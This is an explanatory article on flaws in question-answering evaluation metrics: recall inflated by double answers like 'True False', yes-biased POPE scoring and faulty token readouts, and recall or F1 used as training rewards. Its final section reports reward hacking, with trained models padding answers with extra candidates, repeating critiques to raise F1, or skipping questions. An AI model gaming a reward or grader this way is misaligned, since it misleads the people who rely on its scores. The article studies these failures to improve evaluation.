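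The prompt can have an even larger effect. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, ran GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long personal conversations, and changed only the instructions for answering. The average F1 was 18.7% with one prompt, 36.1% with another, and 52.9% with a prompt for terse answers. In their example, the reference answer is "Sweden". The reply "Sweden" scores 1.00, and "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40, or 0.50 if the program removes the article first.

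Chen and colleagues attribute the whole difference to wordiness. They report only F1 for the three runs, so some of the difference could come from better or worse answers. Either way, F1 is a poor basis for comparing two models if only one was told to be brief.

### Why it doesn't carry over to yes/no questions

Adlakha and colleagues analysed only the correct replies that a metric had rejected, because they considered the opposite error, a good score for a bad reply, to be rare. It occurred at rates of 0.4% for exact match and 3.8% for F1, which are both strict metrics. They give no such rate for recall, the metric they recommend, but wrong replies averaged 0.23 on recall, more than twice their average on F1. A reply that repeats the question or answers both yes and no can cause this error on recall.

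They also give no separate result for yes/no questions. HotpotQA contains some, and one of the paper's examples of an over-elaborate answer is a "yes" followed by a remark about band membership, which recall scores correctly. But most of the reference answers were names, dates or phrases, averaging about two words in NaturalQuestions and HotpotQA, and 11 in TopiOCQA. A wrong reply to such a question seldom contains the right answer by accident. For example, a model that names Toronto as the capital of Canada is unlikely to also write "Ottawa". The right answer to a yes/no question, however, is one of two common words, and the prompt often contains both.

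Part of recall's advantage came from partial credit. In the study, containment match, which gives no partial credit, correlated with human judgement at 0.53, compared with 0.60 for recall. A one-word reference answer leaves no room for partial credit, so the two metrics are identical and this advantage disappears.

The correlation also depends on how the four models behaved. Their prompts included a passage containing the answer, so a model that copied out every passage would usually have got a recall of 1. The models mostly answered the question instead. If the sample had included 100 more replies that contained every possible answer, and the judges had rejected them all, the average recall on rejected replies would have risen from 0.23 to 0.46, while the average on accepted replies would have stayed at 0.85.

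Adlakha and colleagues warn that recall is "easy to hack", since a statement and its negation can get the same score. This matters on BoolQ, where the correct answer to 38% of the questions is "no", although they thought it mattered little because question-answering models tend to affirm things.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) measured how large the scoring error can be when the prompt supplies the answer. The study asked models short factual questions in a conversation and counted a reply as correct if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. This rule marks "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" correct when the answer is Edward Hopper. One test used 139 questions that Mistral-7B had got wrong twice. The next message gave the model the correct answer, either as a plain statement or as a note from a search. Under the containment rule, Mistral then scored 72% with the plain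 statement and 71% with the note. When another model graded the full replies, the scores were 55% and 25%. Mistral tended to restate the supplied answer inside a longer sentence, and sometimes that sentence rejected it.

A BoolQ prompt that lists the labels also supplies both the correct answer and the wrong one. Tran's test is therefore closer to BoolQ than the 2023 study is, but it covers one fairly old model and questions chosen because the model kept failing them.

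Recall agreed with the grader in the study by Ross and colleagues partly because of how they instructed the grader. They told it to accept an answer that included the reference answer with extra information or named it in a short list and, if in doubt, to accept any answer in which the reference appeared. These rules are close to a test of whether the answer contains the reference, so recall was bound to track the grader's decisions. They also told the grader to reject answers that contradict the reference, so "True False" would meet one condition for acceptance and arguably one for rejection.

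*Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025) uses a blunter prompt for TriviaQA, which tells the grader to check only whether the correct fact appears anywhere in the response. A more capable grader would not solve this problem, because it would still follow the same rule.

### Different causes, same scores

On NaturalQuestions, the 2023 study compared its four models with FiD, an older system trained on that dataset. These are the scores in per cent:

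| Model | Exact match | Word F1 | Word recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 46.6 | 53.9 | 54.5 |
| Flan-T5 | 41.2 | 50.6 | 54.0 |
| Alpaca | 8.8 | 19.5 | 48.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 | 16.2 | 58.0 |
| Llama-2 | 0.6 | 9.8 | 59.3 |

Llama-2 ranks last by exact match and first by recall. Adlakha and colleagues attribute this to wordy answers. Human judgements support that explanation, since people accepted 80% of the replies they read, although the paper does not break this figure down by model. A rough calculation from F1 and recall suggests that a typical successful Llama-2 reply had about two dozen words when the reference answer had two.

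Model-4 in the fmeval study had nearly the same F1, 0.089 on NaturalQuestions and 0.092 on BoolQ, and an exact-match score of 0 on both. Its only printed reply gave the wrong label and repeated the prompt. A reader can't tell from these scores which of the two models was answering the questions.

Run-on text is another cause of a gap between recall and the other scores. In the AWS example about *Inception*, the model gave the right date in its first sentence and then kept going. Recall was 1.0, precision 0.11 and F1 0.19, and the remaining accuracy metrics were all 0. AWS concluded that the answer was right but the response too verbose, though the extra text wasn't really part of the answer. Without any change of metric, a stop string that ended generation after the first sentence would have raised precision to 3/7 and F1 to 0.60, with recall still at 1.

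Run-on text can also make a scorer miss a correct answer. Tran found that Llama-3-8B continued past its end-of-turn token and repeated its answer after a stray role marker. The marker was stuck to the answer, so whole-word matching missed the answer. Cutting each reply at the first marker changed between 9% and 19% of the model's correct/incorrect labels after the second message.

The scores can even be identical for a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer. The three replies below all respond to the garlic and onion question, whose reference answer is "True". The first two are made up. After normalisation, each reply has 16 distinct words, including "true". If the program counts distinct words, all three get an exact match and quasi-exact match of 0, a precision of 0.06, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.12.

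| Reply | Correct? | Contains both labels? | Prompt words in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| True. Garlic and onion both belong to the genus Allium, which also includes leeks, chives, scallions and shallots. | Yes | No | 5 of 16 |
| False. It is true that garlic and onion look alike, but they belong to separate families. | No | Yes | 6 of 16 |
| The prompt repeated | No answer | Yes | 16 of 16 |

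The last two columns do separate them, and an evaluator can compute both automatically.

### Counting the labels

The most useful number is the share of replies that contain both labels, which also limits how much recall can be inflated. Let *c* be the share of replies that contain only the correct label and *b* the share that contain both. Word recall is then *c* + *b*. If every reply with a single label means what that label says, the model's real accuracy is between *c* and *c* + *b*. For example, if recall is 0.90 and 30% of replies contain both labels, accuracy is between 0.60 and 0.90. If all replies contain both, accuracy could be anything from 0 to 1.

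An evaluator can get similar information from an existing scoring program by running it again with every reference answer reversed. The second run's recall is *w* + *b*, so the two recalls add up to 1 + *b* − *n*. A model that gives one label per question gets a total of 1, whatever its accuracy, and a model that always writes "True False" gets 2. If the total is above 1, the share of replies with both labels is at least the amount above 1.

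These counts include some false alarms. A correct reply may mention both labels in its explanation, especially if they are "yes" and "no", as in "Yes, there is no difference". A model that restates the question before it answers will also trigger the check. Replies with only one label can be misread too. "That is not true" contains only "true", so the count treats it as an answer of "True". If the labels are "True" and "False" and the model writes "Yes", the reply counts as having neither.

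Another check is to average word recall separately over the questions whose correct answer is "True" and those whose correct answer is "False". A model that always writes both labels gets 1 on each group, while one that always writes "True" gets 1 on the first and 0 on the second. An excellent model also gets close to 1 on both, so this check can't distinguish it from one that writes both labels. On BoolQ, however, a recall very close to 1 is suspicious, because the dataset's creators matched only 90% of its reference answers when they relabelled a sample. The model may be writing both labels, or it may have seen the answers in training.

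Word precision can also reveal double answers. "True False" has a precision of exactly 1/2 on every question. A model that writes bare labels and gets half of them right has the same average, so the evaluator has to look at the individual scores, which are all 1/2 for double answers and a mixture of 1s and 0s for bare labels. A model that always writes "Answer: True" or "Answer: False" also gets 1/2 when it is right, but it gets 0 when it is wrong, so the evaluator also has to check that there are no zeros.

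This check misses double answers that contain extra words. For example, "The answer is True or False" has five words after normalisation, so its precision is 1/5. The check also misses replies that repeat the prompt, because their precision is usually far below 1/2. To detect those, the evaluator can calculate in advance the precision that a copy of each prompt would get and compare it with the precision of the replies.

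### Comparing the reply with the prompt

Word overlap with the prompt is the obvious test for repeated input, but the direction of the measurement matters. The share of the *reply's* words that come from the prompt is misleading, because "True" is in the prompt and so the bare answer "True" gets 100%. Adlakha and colleagues use a measure of this kind to check whether a model keeps to the passages it was given. For them, a high score is a good sign, and Flan-T5 scored 94% on NaturalQuestions.

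The share of the *prompt's* words that appear in the reply works better. It is 1/16 for the bare "True", 5/16 for the correct explanation in the table above, and 16/16 for a repeated prompt. A long reply can still contain many of the prompt's common words by chance, so it helps to look for long runs of the prompt's words in the same order. The search should cover the whole reply, because a model may write a label before it repeats the prompt, as model-4 and model-5 did.

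Overlap doesn't detect double answers, since "False True" contains only two of the prompt's 16 words. It also can't show whether a model that copied the question went on to answer it. The *Inception* reply repeats the whole question and is correct, and a reasoning model that restates the problem before solving it would also have high overlap. If every reply starts with a copy of the prompt, the software that ran the model may have added it.

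### Scoring an extracted answer

An evaluator can extract one label from each reply and score only that label. For a model that gives one clear answer per question, the resulting accuracy should be close to word recall. A much lower accuracy suggests that recall included words that were not the answer. The simplest extraction rule uses the first label in the reply. On the garlic and onion question, it gives "False" for model-4, "True" for model-5 and "False" for model-6. All three have a word recall of 1, but only model-5 is correct under this rule.

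The size of the drop depends on the rule for extracting answers. If a model always writes "True False", the first-label rule extracts "True" every time and gives an accuracy of 62% on BoolQ, which looks like the score of a weak model that answers normally. A rule that treats double answers as invalid would give an accuracy of 0.

The drop can also come from the parser. If a model starts each reply by writing that it has to decide whether the statement is true or false, the first-label rule extracts "True" every time, however good the final answers are. Recall would be near 1 and the extracted accuracy about 62%, the same as for "True False". Both numbers could then be wrong, and comparing them would not show which replies contained a real answer.

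### Reading a sample

AWS recommends manually reviewing some of the replies alongside the metrics. The rarer a problem is, the more replies it may take to find it. If 10% of a model's replies are double answers, a random sample of ten has a 35% chance of containing none, and a sample of 25 still has a 7% chance.

A sample with no bad replies therefore doesn't show that there are none. If a fraction *p* of the replies are bad, the chance of seeing none in *n* random replies is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The rule of three uses this value as the upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence, when a sample contains no bad replies. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) applies the rule to a check on a model grader. People reviewed 25 cases in which the grader seemed to have raised a false alarm and found no clear false alarms. The rate could still be as high as about 12%. With 100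 cases, the limit would be about 3%.

That review also shows why it is useful to read the replies. In 22 of the 25 cases, the reply contained an error, but not the one the automatic label was meant to detect. The two measures disagreed because they measured different things, and further statistics on the scores would not have revealed that.

The report that fmeval produces includes examples of the highest- and lowest-scoring prompts, according to Schwöbel and colleagues. If a model repeats the prompt or gives a double answer only some of the time, reading the replies with the highest and lowest F1 is a poor way to find these cases. A repeated prompt scores about 0.12 and a double answer 0.67, which puts both between wrong bare labels at 0 and correct ones at 1. It is better to read replies with a recall of 1 and an F1 below 1, and to add a random sample to estimate how common the problem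 is.

Readers also disagree with each other. Two people labelled 300 replies for Tran, and they agreed on 253 of the 272 that both found clear enough to decide. Before they start, readers need a rule for replies like Model-5's, which has the correct label at the start and "True False" near the end.

Using a model to read the replies is faster but introduces its own errors. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) rejects model grading altogether, because the grading protocol marked refusals to answer as correct between 11% and 65% of the time, depending on the system under test. Grading the same 50 outputs 20 times gave accuracies from 0.30 to 0.38. Chen and colleagues warn that lenient grading prompts can reverse the ranking of the methods they compare. A grader for yes/no replies needs an instruction to reject any reply that doesn't settle on one label, and a trial on a few double answers and repeated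 prompts before use.

### When there is no gap

A small gap doesn't rule out inflated recall either. If a model gives one bare label on 90% of the questions and both labels on the rest, its recall is only about three points higher than its F1, which few people would notice. Yet the double answers have raised its recall by about five points compared with guessing on those questions. A model that always answers "True" has no gap. All its scores on BoolQ are 0.62, and only its yes-rate, the share of questions scored as answered yes, shows that it always gives the same answer.

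A gap between recall and the other scores is a reason to read a model's replies, as Schwöbel and colleagues did, and any decision to drop the model has to be based on those replies. An evaluator who dropped every model with a large gap would also have dropped Llama-2 in the 2023 study, where the gap arose because the model answered in sentences.

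## When every answer is read as yes: recall on image questions

An uninformative model can get a perfect score on class recall as well as word recall. Class recall counts questions instead of words, and a model maximizes it by answering yes every time. The clearest examples come from POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), a benchmark for vision-language models, which take an image as well as text. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, designed it to measure how often these models report objects that are not in the picture.

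POPE consists of six questions, such as "Is there a chair in the image?", about each of 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a dataset whose annotators marked the objects in each picture. Three of the six name an object in the photograph and three name an absent one, so yes is the correct answer to half of the 3,000 questions. POPE has three versions, or splits, which differ only in the absent objects. These are chosen at random in the random split, and are the most common objects in the dataset in the popular split. The adversarial split uses objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture, such as a keyboard where there is a laptop.

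### The score for always answering yes

Precision here means class precision, the share of questions scored as yes whose correct answer is yes. A model that always answers yes gets these scores:

- recall = 1,500 / 1,500 = 1
- precision = 1,500 / 3,000 = 1/2
- F1 = (2 × 1 × 1/2) / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3

These are also the word scores of "True False" on BoolQ.

A model that always answers no is just as uninformative and has the same accuracy of 1/2, but its recall and F1 are 0. If a model ignores the image and answers yes to a share *q* of the questions, its expected recall is *q*, its precision is 1/2 and its F1 is 2*q* / (2*q* + 1). Flipping a coin gives an F1 of 0.50, and answering yes more often raises it towards 0.67. BoolQ has a larger share of yes answers, so always answering yes there would give a class F1 of 0.77.

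When half the correct answers are yes, accuracy = 1/2 + recall − yes-rate, where the yes-rate is the share of questions the model answers yes. Recall therefore reflects ability only to the extent that it exceeds the yes-rate, and for a model that always answers yes the difference is 0. If a paper omits the yes-rate, readers can calculate it on a balanced benchmark as recall / (2 × precision).

### Models that answer yes

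Li and colleagues tested five models. These are the results on the adversarial split, in per cent:

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.00 | 50.00 | 100.00 | 66.67 | 100.00 |
| LLaVA | 50.77 | 50.39 | 99.87 | 66.98 | 99.10 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 50.67 | 50.34 | 99.33 | 66.82 | 98.67 |
| InstructBLIP | 74.37 | 67.67 | 93.33 | 78.45 | 68.97 |
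| MiniGPT-4 | 66.60 | 62.45 | 83.27 | 71.37 | 66.67 |

The three models with the highest recall did no better than chance. Li and colleagues chose F1 as their main metric. It ranks the models sensibly but makes the gaps between them look small. LLaVA is 4 points behind MiniGPT-4 on F1 and 16 points behind on accuracy.

Li and colleagues reported the yes-rate to help analyse how the models behaved. They called the three models overconfident based on this rate, because answering yes almost every time had lowered the models' accuracy on questions whose answer was no. The evaluation toolkit EvalScope includes the yes-rate among its five POPE metrics.

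The yes-rate also weakens one of the paper's arguments for POPE, that the benchmark is stable because LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.67 and 68.65 when Li and colleagues rephrased the question in four ways. A model that answers "yes" to everything gets 66.67 however the question is phrased. Their check against image captions is more convincing. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" about 1,445 objects and mentioned only five of them in its captions, while InstructBLIP answered "no" about 1,303 and mentioned none. They ran this check only on these two models because the others gave too few "no" answers.

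A model with a high yes-rate may still be able to recognize what is in an image. LLaVA scored higher than MiniGPT-4 on two datasets of more general image questions, A-OKVQA (50.5 vs. 38.7) and GQA (47.6 vs. 42.2).

Newer models balance yes and no answers better. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) tested 17 open models and found yes-rates from 41% to 65% on the adversarial split. Recall was still a poor guide to quality. InternVL2.5-26B-MPO had the highest recall, 95.9%, and the highest yes-rate, but the lowest F1.

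Some of that recall came from wrong answers. Two people relabelled the photographs for Neuhaus and Hein and found that 9.3% of the questions marked yes should have been marked no, while another 13.8% were ambiguous. A model that correctly answered no to the mislabelled questions could not have a recall above 90.7%. InternVL2.5-26B-MPO answered no to only 61 of the 1,500 questions marked yes, so at least 78 of the yes answers counted as correct were about objects that weren't in the photographs. Only 1.7% of the questions marked no were mislabelled. After the labels are corrected and the ambiguous questions removed, yes is the correct answer to about 43% of the questions, so a yes-rate somewhat below 50% is not a sign of bias towards no.

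The tendency to answer yes can also return when the task changes. *VaPR* (2025) found that versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL favoured yes on NaturalBench, a harder set of paired images and questions. *Cure or Poison?* (2025) moved the written question into the image. The yes-rates of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP rose to 0.99, while accuracy fell from 84.0% to 55.0% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 74.4% to 54.0% for InstructBLIP. Qwen2.5-VL improved under the same change, from 80.2% to 84.3%. On a balanced benchmark, a yes-rate of 0.99 would limit accuracy to 51%, so either more than half of the correct answers were yes or the paper calculates its yes-rate differently.

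*System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) proposes that excess attention to the system part of the input, in the models' later layers, contributes to the bias toward yes. Redistributing that attention changed some answers from yes to no and affected yes/no questions more than other kinds.

### Parsers that default to yes

The scoring program can also produce a yes-rate near 100%. Li and colleagues warned that their results could be inaccurate because their method matches words, and models occasionally reply without using "yes" or "no". The size of the error depends on how the program labels such replies.

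*eval pope*, a copy of the POPE scoring script used for LLaVA, keeps the text before an answer's first full stop, deletes commas and splits the rest at spaces. If one of the resulting words is "No", "no" or "not", the script counts the answer as no. Otherwise, it counts the answer as yes. The table shows how the script classifies some replies to a question about a chair.

| Reply | What it means | Scored as |
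|---|---|---|
| Yes. | Yes | Yes |
| (nothing) | No answer | Yes |
| I cannot see a chair. | No | Yes |
| There isn't one. | No | Yes |
| NO | No | Yes |
| Yes, no doubt about it. | Yes | No |
| Yes No | Both | No |

A model that returned nothing would get a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, the same scores as MultiModal-GPT on the adversarial split. Li and colleagues' own program takes replies as text and reports the yes-rate, but its published instructions don't explain how it handles a reply with neither label. If it also defaults to yes, some of the replies counted as yes in 2023 may have contained neither label.

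The same problem affects refusals. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) gave nine models black images in place of the real ones, and the two Qwen3-VL models refused to answer or pointed out the problem with the image in 93–98% of cases. The study used several standard refusals in its measurements. The LLaVA script would count "The image is completely black" as yes and "The image is not visible" as no.

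Double answers have the opposite effect in the LLaVA script, which counts an answer as no if its first sentence contains "no", even if it also contains "yes". A model that always wrote "Yes No" would have a class recall of 0, and the script would crash when it tried to divide by zero to compute precision. How the script counts a repeated question depends on the prompt. A copy of "Is there a chair in the image?" counts as yes, but if the prompt also says to answer yes or no, the copy contains "no" and counts as no.

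The yes-rate alone therefore can't show whether a model always answers yes or a parser always defaults to it. An evaluator can find out by counting how many replies scored as yes contain the word. A parser also doesn't need a default. The one in *ESC* (2026) checks for an opening "yes" or "no", then for phrases such as "cannot see", then for either label anywhere in the reply, and marks the reply as unknown if it finds none of these.

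### The 2026 audit of POPE scoring

Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Some evaluation programs compare the scores for "yes" and "no" directly instead of reading the reply, a method called a readout. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, found that a readout can give badly wrong results if it compares the wrong tokens.

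Researchers trying to reproduce published results for LLaVA-1.5-7B got a higher F1 on the adversarial split than the baselines they had planned to beat. This led them to examine a readout that compares token 3582 ("yes") with token 1217 ("no"). The model's vocabulary has eight tokens for these two words, covering each with and without a capital letter and a preceding space. The prompt ends with a marker for the assistant's turn, so the model starts its answer with a space and a capital letter. Across 9,000 questions, it wrote token 3869 (" Yes") 3,893 times and token 1939 (" No") 5,107 times, and never wrote either of the tokens that the readout compares.

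Jayakumar and Thilak then scored the same answers with a readout that covers all eight tokens. This table shows both sets of results on the adversarial split, with 1,500 questions in each column.

| Readout and result | Correct answer yes | Correct answer no |
|---|---|---|
| Eight tokens: scored as yes | 1,174 | 182 |
| Eight tokens: scored as no | 326 | 1,318 |
| Two tokens: scored as yes | 1,438 | 842 |
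| Two tokens: scored as no | 62 | 658 |

The model wrote "No" 1,644 times, and the two-token readout scored 924 of those answers as yes. On 264 of them the correct answer was yes, so the readout turned the model's mistakes into correct answers. On the other 660 it turned correct answers into mistakes. It read every "Yes" as yes. The scores changed as follows:

- Recall rose from 1,174 / 1,500 = 0.783 to 1,438 / 1,500 = 0.959.
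- Precision fell from 1,174 / 1,356 = 0.866 to 1,438 / 2,280 = 0.631.
- F1 fell from 0.822 to 0.761.
- The yes-rate rose from 0.452 to 0.760.
- Accuracy fell from 0.831 to 0.699.

The faulty readout raised recall, so someone who looked only at recall would have thought the model had improved. F1 fell by 6 points, less than half the drop in accuracy, because the higher recall offset some of the lost precision.

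The other two splits show the same pattern:

| Split | "No" answers read as yes | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 56% | 0.783 → 0.959 | 0.866 → 0.631 | 0.822 → 0.761 |
| Popular | 48% | 0.794 → 0.961 | 0.914 → 0.680 | 0.850 → 0.796 |
| Random | 40% | 0.794 → 0.961 | 0.965 → 0.746 | 0.871 → 0.840 |

The readout misread the model's "No" as yes more often when the correct answer was yes. In those cases, it scored about 81% of the answers as yes on every split. When the correct answer was no, it did so for 50% on the adversarial split, 41% on the popular split and 31% on the random split. The unused tokens may therefore still reflect how far the model leans towards yes. Jayakumar and Thilak can't confirm this, because they saved which of the two scores was higher but not the scores themselves.

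### Other models and the InstructBLIP result

Jayakumar and Thilak repeated the test on four more models. They tried the two readouts built for LLaVA-1.5, a third that looks up the right tokens for each model, and a parser that searches the written reply for the first "yes" or "no". The table shows F1 on the adversarial split.

| Model | Two LLaVA-1.5 tokens | Eight LLaVA-1.5 tokens | Model's own tokens | Text search |
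|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.761 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.852 | 0.852 |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 0.707 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.667 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-LLaMA2-7B | 0.775 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.846 | 0.846 |

The LLaVA-1.5 token numbers stand for different words in the vocabularies of LLaVA-1.6-Mistral and Qwen2-VL. With two tokens, the readout scored essentially every answer as yes, for an F1 of 0.667, and with eight it scored every answer as no, for an F1 of 0. Both results are meaningless, but the 0.667 is harder to recognize as a bug because it could pass for the score of a weak model.

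The text search failed on InstructBLIP. The search, which covered up to six tokens of the reply, gave an F1 of 0.667 on all three splits, the score for always answering yes. The readout based on the model's own tokens gave 0.82 to 0.88. According to Jayakumar and Thilak, the decoded text did not begin with the answer, so the search found its first "yes" or "no" in the wrong place.

The paper doesn't include any of that text, so it is unclear whether the text always contained "yes" or whether the program returned yes when it found neither label. A default of yes would also explain why a storage error during a repeat run of mPLUG-Owl2 left only yes answers.

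Changing the prompt can change a model's answers, and so its yes-rate, even when the answers are read correctly. On 500 adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral had a recall of 0.912 with the LLaVA-1.5 prompt format and 0.788 with its own. Its yes-rate fell from 0.546 to 0.414, while its F1 hardly changed, at 0.872 and 0.862.

### The recommended readout

Jayakumar and Thilak recommend the following procedure:

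1. Use the model's own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, to find every single-token form of "yes" and "no".
2. Run about 100 questions with the exact prompt format and record the first token of each answer. If a form of either label is missing from the lists, add it.
3. For each question, compare the highest score among the yes tokens with the highest among the no tokens.
4. Publish the token and the decoded text for every question, so that others can check the scoring.

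The readout takes the highest score on each list because a model that always picks its most likely token writes the one with the highest score overall. If that token is on either list, the readout returns the answer the model would have written, unless a yes token and a no token tie for first place. Exact ties happened on 8 of 3,000 questions in a separate run. Adding up the scores on each list could give a different answer, because the total includes forms the model never writes.

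The guarantee fails when the first token isn't a label. If a reply begins "There is no chair", the readout compares two tokens the model didn't generate, which is the same flaw as in the two-token version. Adding "There" to one of the lists wouldn't help, since "There is a chair" starts the same way. The readout never returns an invalid answer, so the evaluator has to check the recorded first tokens to see how often this happens.

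### Whether published results are affected

Nobody has shown that a published POPE result used the two-token readout. Jayakumar and Thilak looked at six papers that report LLaVA-1.5-7B baselines on the adversarial split, and none states its readout. The readout alone moved F1 by 6.13 points, which is large enough to matter because five of the six papers report smaller improvements.

The baselines range from 73.54 to 82.07 for what should be the same model. Two are below the 76.08 that the faulty readout gave in the audit, and the other four are within three points of the corrected 82.21. Differences in prompts or numerical precision could also produce this spread, so readers can't tell from the scores which readout a paper used.

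The code page for *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* describes the two-token comparison as POPE's reference evaluator. The paper doesn't repeat this claim, and Li and colleagues' program takes text answers, which have no token numbers to mix up. A study that parsed text the same way would have avoided this error, though its parser could still have defaulted to yes.

The main audit also covers only one model, which Jayakumar and Thilak ran in a compressed 4-bit form. The shift could be larger or smaller at full precision. Testing whether the published improvements are real would require rerunning each method and its baseline with the same readout and precision.

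## What happens when recall is used as a training reward

When a faulty metric is used for training and not just evaluation, it changes the model as well as giving it the wrong score. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward is word recall, adding a second candidate answer never lowers the score, so a model that occasionally names two candidates can learn to do it every time. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a higher reward without doing the task better.

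The evidence comes mostly from open questions. Some of the datasets below include yes/no questions, but no study trained a model on a yes/no benchmark. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that developers usually remove true/false questions from training data or rewrite them as fill-in-the-blank questions, because a model can answer them correctly without sound reasoning. For questions with a short answer, exact match and F1 are common rewards, according to *An Efficient Rubric-based Generative Verifier for Search-augmented LLMs* (2025).

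### Why a second candidate pays

Suppose a model's best candidate has a 40% chance of being right and its second-best has a 25% chance, and each is a single word. These are the expected rewards:

| Answer | Exact match | Word recall | Word F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Both candidates | 0 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

Under recall, adding any candidate with some chance of being right raises the expected reward. Under F1, the expected reward for naming two candidates is 2/3 of their combined probability, so adding the second raises the expected reward only if it is more than half as likely to be right as the first. Under exact match, adding a second candidate never raises the expected reward.

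On a yes/no question, the F1 condition is the two-thirds threshold again, applied to the model's confidence in each answer.

The habit could also be hard to undo. GRPO, a common training method, compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same question. Once every sampled answer to a question is "True False", they all get the same reward, so training on that question no longer pushes the model to pick one answer.

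The HotpotQA script's exception for yes/no questions removes the incentive to answer "yes no" by scoring that answer 0. The evaluation code of OpenSPG's KAG project has a similar rule.

### A recall reward in practice

Wang and colleagues trained models to compare two responses, write critiques of them, and pick the better one. To reward good critiques as well as the right choice, they had another language model compare each set of critiques with a human's. Recall here is the share of the human's points that the trained model also made.

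Recall looked like the best option at first. On 49 annotated examples, with Gemini 2.5 Pro making the comparison, using recall correctly showed whether the critique was good in 46 cases, and using F1 did so in 42. But when Wang and colleagues used recall as the reward, the model learned to write too many critiques. Its reward went up and its benchmark results got worse, though Wang and colleagues give no figures for either change.

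Adlakha and colleagues had also found that, of the word-matching metrics they tested, recall agreed best with human judgement. Both comparisons used answers from models that had not been trained to maximize recall, so neither could show how well recall would work as a reward.

Wang and colleagues switched to F1, which worked for longer. Late in extended training, the model began repeating the same critiques. Its reward for critiques rose unreasonably while its reward for choosing the better response fell. Repetition can raise F1 if the program counts every copy. If the model writes one critique that matches the human's and one that doesn't, precision is 1/2, but writing the matching one three times raises it to 3/4. The team then instructed the grader to check for repeated arguments first.

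Rewarding only the final choice would have prevented both tricks, but it would also reward flawed reasoning, because a model choosing between two options can often be right for bad reasons. Wang and colleagues found that about 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with flawed critiques, as did 44% of one 7B model's. Training on yes/no questions would have the same problem, even if the program extracted exactly one label from every reply.

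### Conflicting results on exact match and F1

In *ZEROSEARCH*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions by searching, with a second language model standing in for the search engine. When they used exact match as the reward in preliminary experiments, the models gave excessively long answers. The researchers interpreted this as an attempt to include the correct answer somewhere, so they switched to F1.

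That is puzzling, because exact match can't reward extra words, and the paper defines it in the usual strict way for its evaluation.

The reward may really have been containment match, which would produce exactly this behaviour, or the answers may have grown for some other reason. Exact match gives every wrong answer 0 whatever its length, so a model that seldom scores has little pressure to be brief. The paper gives a formula for the F1 reward but not for the exact-match one, so we would need the code from those early runs to settle the question. Sun and colleagues also used F1 to train the competing methods, so their main results don't compare the two rewards.

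Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, did compare the two rewards and found the opposite effect on length. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 to search Wikipedia and answer questions from NaturalQuestions and HotpotQA. Over the first 250 training steps, answers averaged 2.85 words with the F1 reward and 2.42 with exact match, assuming the paper's unit is words. The difference makes sense, since adding one word to a correct two-word answer lowers F1 to 0.8 and exact match to 0. Because both averages are under three words, few of these answers can have been long lists of candidates.

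Exact-match training also gave better average results over seven test datasets, even when the test metric was F1:

| Reward | 7B model: exact match | 7B model: F1 | 3B model: exact match | 3B model: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

The advantage is clear for the larger model but tiny for the smaller one. Xu and colleagues' analysis suggests that the F1 reward did poorly because the model left questions unanswered, although they first attribute the results to the longer answers. When F1 training collapsed, the model had stopped answering many questions, while its accuracy on those it did answer stayed about the same. A missing answer and a wrong one both got a reward of 0, so the model lost nothing by skipping a question it would have got wrong.

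The paper's fix, in the last row, subtracts 0.1 from the reward if the model doesn't search and another 0.1 if it doesn't answer. With these penalties, F1 beat exact match on all four averages. But exact match wasn't tested with the same penalties, so the table doesn't show which metric would be the better reward if both had them. Exact match also gives 0 for a missing answer, and the paper doesn't explain why it was less prone to the same collapse.

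A yes/no reward needs a similar distinction between invalid replies and wrong labels, because if both score 0, the reward gives no incentive to answer. Wang and colleagues gave −1 for an invalid format, 0 for the wrong choice and at least 1 for the right one.

### Penalties for long answers

Another way to discourage extra candidates is to reduce the reward as their number grows. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, tried this on a model that names the emotions a person shows in a video, without a fixed list of labels to choose from. Their metric ignores synonyms, so adding one does not lower the score, and each additional word gives another chance of a match. The trained model wrote long lists of emotions.

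They tested three penalties that multiply the reward by a number when the model names more emotions than the reference contains. The table shows the multipliers for two cases and the resulting test scores.

| Multiplier | Six words, three in the reference | Two words, one in the reference | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / (number of extra words + 1) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 67.60 |
| Reference words / words written | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67.79 |
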